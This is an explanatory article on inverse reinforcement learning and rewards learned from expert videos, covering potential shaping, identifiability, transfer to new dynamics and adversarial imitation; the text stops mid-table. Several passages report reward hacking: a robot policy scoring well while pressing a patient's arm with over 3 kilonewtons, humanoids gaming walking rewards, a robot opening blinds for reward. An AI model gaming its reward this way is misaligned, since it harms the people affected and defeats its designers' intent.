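# Rewards learned from watching experts, and how well they hold up in new situations

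## The task: a reward from recordings of experts, without actions or scores

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores. The function that produces the scores is called the reward, and a person usually writes it. A learned reward is instead fitted to data, in this case recordings of skilled behaviour. These recordings, called expert observations, are sequences of states or video frames that include neither the expert's actions nor any scores. *GORDON* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, frames the problem as using image-only videos of a task to find a function of the state that reflects progress toward completion and that reinforcement learning can then optimise.

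Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour assumed to be good, an idea that dates from around 2000. Much of its appeal is that the reward is a function, so it can score situations no expert recorded, such as a kitchen, a robot or a mistake that appears in no video. Those scores may not be reliable.

### A robot arm and a saucepan lid

*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced 100 simulated tasks for the Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. In one task, the arm must take the lid off a saucepan. The attempt succeeds, and the arm receives a reward of 1, only when the gripper is holding the lid while a proximity sensor in the scene detects the lid. At every other moment the reward is 0.

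The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Its *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the pan and lid. An *observation* is the part of the state the agent receives, such as a camera image, which may not show how firmly the fingers grip the knob. An *action* is a command, such as a velocity for each joint. The *dynamics* determine how the state changes in response. For example, the lid rises only if the fingers have closed on it. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, without the earlier history. The *reward* is a number for each step, and the *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions.

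Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With γ = 0.99, lifting the lid at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and lifting it at step 100 about 0.37, so the faster policy has the higher return. In general, a reward may depend on both state and action, but one fitted to recordings without actions can depend only on states, transitions between states, or stretches of video.

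### Why people avoid writing the reward by hand

The reward in the lid task is sparse. An arm that moves at random will almost never grasp a lid and raise it, so it gets no reward to learn from. Engineers therefore write dense rewards, with points for approaching the lid, closing the fingers and raising the lid, and then adjust the points until training works. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used in all eight publications whose researchers described how they had designed their rewards.

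The rewards people write are often wrong even when the task is easy. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world where it had to keep itself fed and could eat only when it was not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert intended. The experts tended to judge each situation separately, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. In the lid task, an expert might make the same mistake by giving 0.1 for every step on which the gripper touches the lid and 1 for lifting it, which ends the attempt. Touching the lid for 100 steps would then earn 10 before discounting, so the arm would do best by never lifting it.

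Hand-written rewards also distort comparisons between algorithms. The maintainers of Meta-World, a suite of robot tasks, replaced its rewards, but papers kept comparing results obtained with the old rewards to results obtained with the new ones. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran the methods with both sets of rewards. On a set of ten tasks, changing the reward raised the success rate of one algorithm, PaCo, from 26.2% to 73.6%, but raised that of another, Soft Modularization, only from 71.4% to 84.9%.

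Language models now write reward code, often better than people do, but the process still involves repeatedly proposing a reward, training a policy on it and revising it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on several benchmarks. In one task, where a robot scratches a patient's itch, a policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

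### The alternative: guess the actions and copy them

Recordings of people doing things well are plentiful, but they rarely contain actions. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) contrasts online videos with demonstrations in which someone guides a robot's arm by hand. Guiding the arm produces a record of both joint angles and torques, while a video of a person at work contains only frames, often from an awkward viewpoint and always of a body unlike the robot's.

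One response is to infer the missing actions and imitate them, without using a reward. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) gave the standard form of this approach. The agent first acts at random and records each action with the states before and after it. It uses this data to fit an inverse dynamics model, P(a | s, s′), the probability that action *a* led from state *s* to state *s′*. For each pair of consecutive states in the expert's recording, the model gives the most probable action. Supervised learning then fits a policy to the resulting pairs of state and action, which is called behavioural cloning. If the agent can practise further, it runs the new policy, adds the experience to its data and repeats the cycle.

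The method needs relatively few interactions with the environment. Torabi and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, using between 1,000 random steps (for balancing a pole) and 500,000 (for making a four-legged "ant" run) to train the inverse model. They mainly compared it with GAIL, which trains a policy against a classifier that separates expert from learner and which, unlike their method, had access to the expert's actions. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many interactions to match their method. The two methods eventually performed almost equally well on the ant task, but the cloned policy did worse than GAIL at driving a car up a hill.

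This line of work is strong in late 2026. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) turn a video of human hands into a video of a robot doing the same thing, label it with actions using an inverse dynamics model, and train a policy on the result. On seven tasks for which they had no robot demonstrations, average success across two real robots rose from 2.1% to 60.0%. But they had 50 human videos of each task, so the recordings covered the tasks, though not the robot's body. The inverse dynamics model is a weak point. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), such models need a lot of data to cover a robot's actions and generalise poorly beyond that data.

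Cloning has a deeper limit that better action labels do not remove. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cloned policy that makes one error can drift into states the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) adds that pure imitation cannot surpass the demonstrator because it has no measure of how well the task is going, which a reward provides. If the arm knocks the lid onto the table, which no expert did, a good reward would still score picking it up above leaving it there, and the agent could learn how to pick it up through practice.

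This requires much more practice than cloning. The score for the fallen lid is also an extrapolation that can't be checked against the recordings, and many different rewards would fit the same expert behaviour.

### From recordings to a trained policy

In most methods, an engineer first collects recordings, fits a scoring function to them, tests the function on behaviour whose quality is already known, trains a policy against it, and finally measures success by some other means. For the lid, this is the two-condition check, which the agent has no access to during training. This final measurement matters because a rising learned reward could equally mean that the arm is lifting lids or that it has found a pose the function happens to score highly.

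The scoring function can be a classifier that separates expert from learner, a video model, a diffusion model (a generator that builds images out of noise) or an estimate of progress through the task. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) used a video model in a method named VIPER. They trained the model to predict the next frame of expert videos, tested whether it scored expert behaviour above random movement, and then rewarded an agent for producing frames to which the model assigned a high probability.

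Rewards of this sort are based on three quantities from probability theory, illustrated here with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. *Likelihood* is the probability a model gives to something observed. For heads, heads, tails it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood, is about −1.94. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a source is. It is 0.67 for this coin, 0.69 for a fair coin and 0 for one that always lands heads. *KL divergence*, $\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, measures how much a distribution *q* differs from another, *p*. If *p* is the 60% coin, the divergence is 0.02 when *q* is a fair coin and 0.51 when *q* is the always-heads coin.

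Escontrela and colleagues use the same coin to warn against maximising likelihood alone. The most likely run of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real runs contain about 600 heads. An agent that only maximises likelihood similarly tends toward the most likely behaviour, which no expert would show. To counter this, they add an exploration bonus, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, regardless of the task.

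### Three ways for a situation to be new

A claim that a learned reward "generalises" can mean very different things, depending on what the recordings lacked.

1. *New states in a known task.* The pan stands where no recording had it, or the arm fumbles in a way no expert did.
2. *A new body, appearance or dynamics.* The task is familiar, but a different arm performs it, the kitchen has other colours, or the lid is heavier. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a worn joint, a low battery or a change in friction can be enough to stop a robot from following the expert's exact sequence of states.
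3. *A new task.* The recordings show drawers and doors, and nobody lifts a lid.

The borders between the three kinds are partly a matter of convention. James and colleagues observe that picking up an apple and picking up a banana could count as one task or two, and they group such cases as "variations" of a single task. Still, each result below falls under one kind. It also matters what other signal the agent received.

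In VIPER's best-known test, Escontrela and colleagues recorded 23 tasks on the Sawyer robot arm and 30 on the Panda, with 20 in common. They did not record the Panda lifting the saucepan lid. The video model still gave higher likelihood to expert videos of that combination than to random movement, and an agent trained on its reward learned the task. Only the pairing of arm and task was new, which is the second kind of novelty, so the result is not evidence about tasks that nobody recorded on any arm. The agent also received VIPER's exploration bonus, so the learned reward was not its only signal.

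### The simulated test suites

Most of the evidence comes from four suites. The *DeepMind Control Suite*, by Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), covers bodies from a pendulum to a humanoid. In nearly every task the reward is between 0 and 1 per step, so the total for an episode of 1,000 steps is at most 1,000. RLBench has its 100 tasks for the Panda arm and gives a reward only on completion. *Meta-World* (2019) has 50 tasks for a Sawyer arm, with dense hand-written rewards. One of its protocols trains on 45 tasks and tests on the other five, which is the third kind of novelty. Adroit, from Rajeswaran and colleagues, is a simulated hand with 24 joints and four tasks: moving a ball, turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail.

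These suites have faults too. Tassa and colleagues found it "surprisingly easy" to write tasks that an agent can solve in unintended ways, and they ran learning agents on every task to find these solutions.

### Misspecification and over-optimisation

*Reward misspecification* is a difference between what a reward scores highly and what the task requires. It is a property of the reward and exists before any training starts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a benchmark for simulated humanoids in which scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward on walking and crawling as the best trained policies. No learning algorithm was used to find those movements. DeepMind (2020) likewise attributes such loopholes to the specification of the task rather than to a flaw in the algorithm. Rewards learned from video can also be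 misspecified. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that they may respond to visual distractors instead of the task.

In *over-optimisation*, the learned reward goes up during training while an outcome that matters gets worse. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which training against a frozen learned reward raised task success but also made the robot handle the wrong object more often, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

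Whether a misspecified reward leads to over-optimisation depends largely on how it is used. Suppose a reward for the lid task gives a high score whenever the gripper hides the lid from the camera. Someone who uses it to pick the best of ten recorded attempts may never notice the fault, because the reward only has to rank those ten correctly. A policy that trains against it for a million steps has many chances to find the hiding pose and stay there. New situations can also expose the fault without any extra training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers check a reward against the scenarios they have in mind, and that the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour on terrain they never considered. For a learned reward, the recordings take the place of those scenarios.

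## What expert recordings can and cannot determine about the reward

Suppose 20 recordings show an expert lifting the lid off the saucepan, and all 20 attempts succeed. A reward of either 1 or 2 for lifting the lid explains this behaviour. A reward of 0 everywhere also explains it, because every policy, including the expert's, is then equally good. More recordings of the same kind would not show which reward is correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of all rewards that fit the data the "feasible set". They observe that most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward.

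Some differences between rewards in the set are harmless in every environment. For example, doubling a reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences are harmless only in the environment where the expert acted, and lead to failure when that environment changes.

### Potential shaping

The best-understood family of equivalent rewards comes from potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* as follows:

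$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 when the gripper is at the lid and 0 elsewhere. Moving to the lid adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving away on the next step subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so the two cancel. If the gripper hovers at the lid instead, each step there adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted total is again exactly zero. A flat reward of 0.1 for every step of touching the lid has no offsetting penalty, so an arm could accumulate reward without ever lifting anything.

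The intermediate potentials cancel in the same way along any sequence of states, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state (if the episode ends, its final state must have potential 0). Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this form of potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, and Skalse and Abate (2024) build much of their analysis in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on that result.

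The guarantee requires a reward that can depend on the next state *s′*. Many algorithms instead fit a reward r(s,a), which depends only on the current state and the action. To write a shaped reward in that form, one replaces Φ(s′) with its expected value under the training dynamics *T*:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

Replacing a reward on transitions with its average over next states doesn't change any policy's expected return in the training environment. But the average is then fixed for that action, so it stays the same when the action starts to have a different effect. Skalse and Abate note that the two rewards are equivalent only under one particular set of dynamics.

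### What happens when two actions swap effects

A small example shows the failure. An agent chooses once between action *a*, which leads to state *x*, and action *b*, which leads to state *y*. The true reward is 1 for reaching *x* and 0 for reaching *y*, and the expert always chooses *a*. A reward of 1 for action *a* and 0 for action *b* fits this behaviour perfectly. Now suppose someone rewires the controls so that *a* leads to *y* and *b* leads to *x*. An agent trained on the action reward still chooses *a*, reaches *y* and earns a true reward of 0. An agent trained on a reward for the resulting state switches to *b* and earns 1.

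Potential shaping can cause the same failure even when the learned reward includes the correct reward for *x*. Suppose γ is 0.9, *y* has a potential of −5, every other state has a potential of 0, and the episode ends one step after the agent reaches *x* or *y*. Shaping then subtracts 4.5 for entering *y* and adds 5 for leaving it, which is worth 4.5 when discounted to the start. The table gives the total that each learned reward assigns to each action.

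| Learned reward | Before the swap (*a*, *b*) | After the swap (*a*, *b*) | Choice after the swap | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for action *a*, 0 for action *b* | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | *a* | 0 |
| 1 for reaching *x*, 0 for reaching *y* | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | *b* | 1 |
| Reward for reaching *x*, plus shaping on the state reached | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | *b* | 1 |
| Reward for reaching *x*, plus shaping absorbed into the actions | 1, 0 | 4.5, −3.5 | *a* | 0 |

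All four rewards agree before the swap, so no recording from the original environment can distinguish between them. The reward in the last row subtracts 4.5 for action *b* because *b* led to *y* during training. After the swap, *b* still has this deduction although it leads to *x*, while *a* leads to *y* and receives the compensating addition without the deduction.

Robots often face milder versions of this swap. A command that lifted a light lid may barely move a heavy one, and the same joint velocities will move a longer arm to a different place. The example is a reason to design rewards that score what happened rather than what the agent did. If the recordings don't include actions, a reward learned from them can only score what happened.

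### A doorway mistaken for the goal

Rewards on states can go wrong in another way. Suppose two rooms are joined by a single door that locks behind anyone who walks through it. People start in one room, a cup stands in the other, and every expert takes the shortest route to the cup. A reward of 1 for passing through the door and nothing for the cup fits the recordings exactly as well as a reward for reaching the cup. The shortest route to the cup begins with the shortest route to the door, so each expert behaves optimally up to that point. Beyond the door there is no more reward to earn, so walking to the cup is as good as anything else.

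In a second building, the cup is in the starting room, three steps from the start, and the door is six steps away in the opposite direction. With γ = 0.9, the door reward gives 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 for walking to the door and 0 for walking to the cup. The agent goes through the door, which locks behind it, so it never reaches the cup.

If a reward measures how typical a frame is of the recordings, an agent that collects it at every step could do well by standing in the doorway. The doorway appears in every recording and looks much the same each time, while the cup may be in a different place in each.

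Recordings of people who start on the far side of the door, or who pass through it and then fail to get the cup, would expose the error. Collections of expert behaviour leave out the failures by design. Still, 20 direct walks to the cup suggest that it matters, because someone who cared only about the door would have no reason to walk straight to the cup afterwards. This inference requires an assumption about how experts behave when their actions don't affect the reward.

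### Three models of how experts choose

Skalse and Abate use the term "behavioural model" for an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour, and analyse the three most common ones. The simplest is that the expert always acts optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

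Here Q\*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. β controls how reliably the expert picks the better option. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, an expert with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. The third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. The expert accounts for its own future randomness when planning, so it tends to avoid routes where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

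An expert's mistakes provide information about the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if either of the two noisy models is correct, the expert's policy determines the reward precisely enough to rank every policy correctly in the training environment. It doesn't determine potential shaping or shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average unchanged, but neither affects the ranking. A perfectly optimal expert's policy reveals only which policies are best, except in trivial cases. Such an expert never picks the second-best or the worst action, so the data don't show how far apart they are.

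These results assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and an expert whose action probabilities are known in every state. The ranking is correct only for the dynamics and discount factor under which the expert acted.

### No guarantee under new dynamics or a new discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that if the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, there are pairs of rewards that both fit the expert but rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment. This holds whatever the true reward is, and for all three behavioural models.

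Their example is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of these three moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to move right averages 1 under both rewards. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the first reward is positive for moving right and the second for moving left. Both rewards depend only on the agent's start and end positions, so leaving actions out of the reward does not remove this ambiguity.

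Changing the discount factor γ causes the same problem if the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate stop, and we add 99 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.99, these changes cancel, since 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. With γ = 0.95, the sum is 99 − 95 = 4, so the detour looks 4 points better than it is. People who train agents often choose γ for convenience, and a person in a video has no known discount factor.

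How serious this is depends on how large the hidden bonuses and offsetting penalties can be. If γ changes only from 0.99 to 0.98, reversing a preference worth 1 point takes a bonus and an offsetting penalty of more than 100 points each. A neural network whose output always lies between 0 and 1 can't produce such values. Skalse and Abate's proofs place no limit on the size of a reward, which is why an arbitrarily small change in dynamics can do maximal damage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw rewards from a bounded set and prove that a reward learned from a single expert can transfer to small local changes in the dynamics. The results are compatible because only the second assumes a bound. Such a bound gives some protection when a lid is slightly heavier than before, but none against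 the swapped actions, because the misleading reward in that example used only the values 0 and 1.

When the data leave several rewards open, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the behaviour whose largest possible loss, over all rewards in the feasible set, is as small as possible. Suppose that only the action reward and the state reward remain in the swapped example. Choosing *a* loses 1 if the state reward is true, and choosing *b* loses 1 if the action reward is true. Tossing a fair coin to decide between them limits the expected loss to 0.5 in either case, and no other choice does better. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the intended use. If it is too high, the builder must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm only estimates how much better one given policy is than another, so the proposal is more a way of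 thinking about the choice than a ready-made tool for training robots.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of this assumes that the behavioural model is correct, which is never quite true for people. As Skalse and Abate mention, people are known to discount the near future more steeply than any constant γ allows, and to give losses more weight than gains.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the optimal policies from any expert who tries every action occasionally and picks the best one most often. It will recover the full ranking of policies only if its sole error is a wrong value of β. Similarly, the maximum-entropy model gives the right ranking only if its sole error is a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error at all.

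Errors about the expert's discount factor or dynamics are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate show that even an arbitrarily small error can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which they describe as very large. For example, an expert with γ = 0.9 will wait three steps for a reward of 1.5 instead of taking 1 immediately, because 1.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.09. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.8 has to infer a later reward of at least 1.95 to explain the same choice.

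Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the conclusion. With β = 1, an expert who values one action 0.02 above another picks it 50.5% of the time. If a finite sample shows 49.5%, the inferred preference points the other way. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen under any continuous behavioural model, though their proof relies on rewards close to zero, where the expert hardly cares what happens. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much reward the resulting policy loses and find a less severe effect, in which an imperfect expert adds an error term that depends on how suboptimal the expert was. Reversing a preference worth 0.02 does little harm by itself, but considerable harm if a later stage of training magnifies it.

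### Experts under two different dynamics

Watching the expert after the swap would have resolved the first example. If the expert now chooses *b*, then *x* was the aim all along, and if the expert sticks with *a*, the action itself mattered. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an exact condition. They assume a maximum-entropy expert whose policy π is fully known. Every reward that explains that policy then has the form

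$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where λ is the weight on entropy and *v* can be any function of the state. The terms containing *v* are potential shaping absorbed into the actions, with Φ = −*v*. A maze with 49 positions thus leaves 49 numbers free.

A second expert pursuing the same reward under different dynamics gives a second equation of this form, and both equations must give the same reward for every state and action. The unknowns are the functions *v*₁ and *v*₂, which each have one value per state. Rolland and colleagues collect the equations in a single matrix and prove that the reward is determined up to an added constant if and only if the rank of that matrix is one less than twice the number of states. Any change to the reward other than adding a constant would then alter the behavior of at least one expert. A builder who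 knows the dynamics can check this condition before recording anyone. Two experts in the same environment with different discount factors can also be enough, if the available actions differ enough in their effects.

Rolland and colleagues show that recordings of any number of experts are not enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A reward might include 5 points for sunshine, but no action brings the sun out, so the experts' choices would not reveal these points. The extra points are harmless as long as the agent can't control the sunshine. But if the learned reward is based on sunlight in a camera image, and the robot in the new kitchen can open the blinds, it may earn more reward by opening them than by doing the task. Rolland and colleagues therefore also seek a weaker guarantee, and give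 a condition under which a reward that fits two experts produces an optimal policy in a particular third environment.

The rank condition has a practical weakness, because it is either met or not, while real data can only show that an expert is approximately optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case with two states and two actions where the condition holds but the learned reward can still be the negative of the true one. The expert's true reward is 1 for being in state 1. In one environment, the actions have no effect. In the other, one action in one state changes the outcome slightly, by a probability β (unrelated to the β of Boltzmann rationality). The rank condition holds for any β above zero. Yet under the negated reward, the expert's behaviour is optimal in the first environment and falls short of optimal in the second only by an amount that shrinks with β. An analyst with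 a limited number of recordings could easily accept this reward, and an agent trained on it would perform badly in a third environment where it can choose to stay in state 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of degree. For each of the two environments, they take the set of all reward changes that leave the expert's behaviour the same, then compute the angles between the two sets. A small angle means that some reward change has almost no effect on the expert's behaviour in either environment. If the angles are large enough and both experts are close enough to optimal under the learned reward, that reward is "ε-transferable" to any dynamics, meaning that a policy optimal for it loses at most ε under the expert's true reward. They also give an algorithm that finds such a reward from a finite number of demonstrations and test the theory in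 a grid world.

### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

If variety in the dynamics matters this much, a builder with a limited budget should deliberately choose the environments in which to record the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has a fixed list of possible environments and picks one each round in which to ask for a demonstration. Changing the friction or the mass of an object is often easier than getting more of an expert's time.

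The method begins with a warm-up, in which the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn until the estimate of the reward is reliable. The algorithm then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to each possible change in the reward. It compares this with what earlier demonstrations have established, and picks the environment that would add the most information about the least-known aspects of the reward.

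After *n* rounds, the loss in the worst of the listed environments is at most of order 1/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second error term, which covers any aspect of the reward that matters there but does not affect behaviour in the listed environments. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known.

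In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different values. Active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The proof does not cover the version that achieved this, which omitted the warm-up. The version with the guarantee caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders aimlessly, which is useful evidence that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

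Another experiment tested the learned rewards on 1,000 sets of dynamics not used in learning, the second of the three kinds of novelty. The agent received no other training signal, and the algorithm computed the best policy for each new environment exactly. After 100 demonstrations across ten environments of uneven variety, the worst-case loss was 0.126 for active selection without the warm-up, 0.136 with it, and 0.196 for taking the environments in turn. A reward learned from 100 demonstrations in a single environment had a worst-case loss of 0.244. Behavioural cloning from a single environment had a loss of 0.200, so copying the expert's actions worked better than learning a reward from the same kind of data. The usual argument for rewards, that they carry over to new conditions where copying fails, held here only when the demonstrations covered several conditions.

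### What changes when the recordings contain no actions

Nearly all of these theorems start from the expert's action probabilities, which video does not contain. Video shows, at best, how often one state follows another. Whether that is enough depends on what the analyst knows about the dynamics. Suppose the expert has two actions, *a* leads to state *x* 80% of the time, *b* leads there 30% of the time, and the expert ends up in *x* in 60% of the recordings. The expert must then be choosing *a* 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the theorems apply. If a third action leads to *x* 55% of the time, the answer is no longer unique, because choosing *a* 20% of the time and the new action 80% of the time also gives 60%.

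The problem is worse when the dynamics are unknown, as they usually are for a person filmed in a kitchen. If nobody in the recordings steps over a puddle, they may dislike doing so or be unable to. The video is therefore consistent with both a reward that penalises stepping over puddles and one that is indifferent to it. The difference matters when a robot with longer legs uses the reward, because it may be able to step over puddles that the person could not. An inverse dynamics model fitted to the robot's own experience does not help, because it does not show what the person could have done.

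The reward is harder to determine when the experts are highly skilled. The positive results rely on the expert's occasional mistakes to show how much worse the alternatives are, and people who collect expert recordings try to avoid mistakes. In the formula of Rolland and colleagues, the reward contains λ log π(a|s). An action the expert takes 1% of the time contributes −4.6λ, and one taken 0.1% of the time contributes −6.9λ. Telling them apart would require watching experts in the same state many hundreds of times. Theorems about how many recordings an agent needs to imitate an expert do not give the number needed to determine the reward, because an agent can imitate an expert without knowing the value of actions the expert avoids.

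The missing actions bring one advantage, because a reward that depends only on the current state cannot contain the absorbed shaping that caused the failure in the swapped example. Rolland and colleagues point out that if the true reward has this form, a single expert can be enough to determine it up to a constant, provided the actions differ enough in their effects. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward by telling the expert and the learner apart, uses state-only rewards for this reason. But the restriction is an assumption about the task. It suits lifting a lid if any way of lifting it will do, but it is wrong if the force on the handle matters and the recorded state does not include force.

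For the lid task, 20 recordings with pans that vary in weight and handle shape should narrow down the reward more than 20 recordings with the same pan. If experts move differently each time and the lid still ends up in the air, rewards that depend on a particular motion no longer fit the recordings. Some recordings should also begin with the gripper already holding the lid, or with the lid lying on the table, so that no intermediate step appears in every recording.

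## Rewards from telling the expert and the learner apart

Adversarial imitation is one way to get a reward from recordings that don't include actions. A classifier called the discriminator estimates whether short pieces of behaviour came from the expert or the learner, and the learner earns a higher reward for pieces that look more like the expert's. As the learner improves, the discriminator has to detect finer differences, so the two networks train against each other.

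GAIL, the best-known method of this kind, compares pairs of states and actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) replaces each pair with a transition (s, s′) from one state to the next, so its method, GAIfO, works from expert observations alone. A transition carries more information than a single state. For example, someone walking forwards and someone walking backwards pass through the same positions, but in the opposite order. GAIfO treats two actions as equal if they have the same effect, which suits a learner that only needs to reproduce the expert's effect on the world.

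### One round of training

Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records its transitions.
2. The discriminator D, a neural network with an output between 0 and 1, adjusts its weights to raise D(s, s′) on expert transitions and lower it on the learner's.
3. Each of the learner's transitions receives the reward −log(1 − D(s, s′)), which rises with D.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using these rewards.

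The two networks pull a single objective in opposite directions:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,s')\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,s')\right)\right]$$

Torabi and colleagues label the learner 1 and the expert 0, so their D is 1 − D here, but the method is the same. They tested it on simulated pendulums and walking robots, where it performed about as well as GAIL without seeing the expert's actions. On most tasks, it also beat their earlier method, which guesses the expert's actions and clones them. In a second set of tests, the learner saw only camera images, and the discriminator received three consecutive frames at a time. The learner fell short of the expert, which had trained on exact states, but matched an agent trained on the task reward from the same kind of images. In all these tests, the learner practised in the environment where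 the expert had acted.

Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP) also use transition pairs, according to *TAD* (2026), a paper on training robot policies from a teacher's trajectories. A motion prior is a score for how closely a movement resembles a set of recordings. Engineers usually combine it with a task reward, for example to make a simulated character walk naturally to a target. Escontrela and colleagues compared AMP, used as the only learned reward, with VIPER, and AMP collapsed on many of the tasks.

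### Why the finished discriminator does not describe the task

Let p_E be the density of a transition in the expert's behaviour and p_π its density in the learner's. For that transition, the discriminator maximises

$$p_E \log D + p_\pi \log(1-D)$$

The derivative with respect to D is p_E/D − p_π/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

$$D^*(s,s') = \frac{p_E(s,s')}{p_E(s,s') + p_\pi(s,s')}$$

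This depends on the learner as much as on the expert. Suppose the saucepan-lid task has only three kinds of transition, and the expert spends 50% of its time approaching the lid, 45% raising it and 5% moving elsewhere. The table shows each learner's share of time on each kind of transition, followed by D\*.

| Transition | Expert | Early learner | Later learner | Matching learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
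| Gripper approaches the lid | 50% | 18%, D\* = 0.74 | 50%, D\* = 0.50 | 50%, D\* = 0.50 |
| Lid rises | 45% | 2%, D\* = 0.96 | 25%, D\* = 0.64 | 45%, D\* = 0.50 |
| Arm moves elsewhere | 5% | 80%, D\* = 0.06 | 25%, D\* = 0.17 | 5%, D\* = 0.50 |

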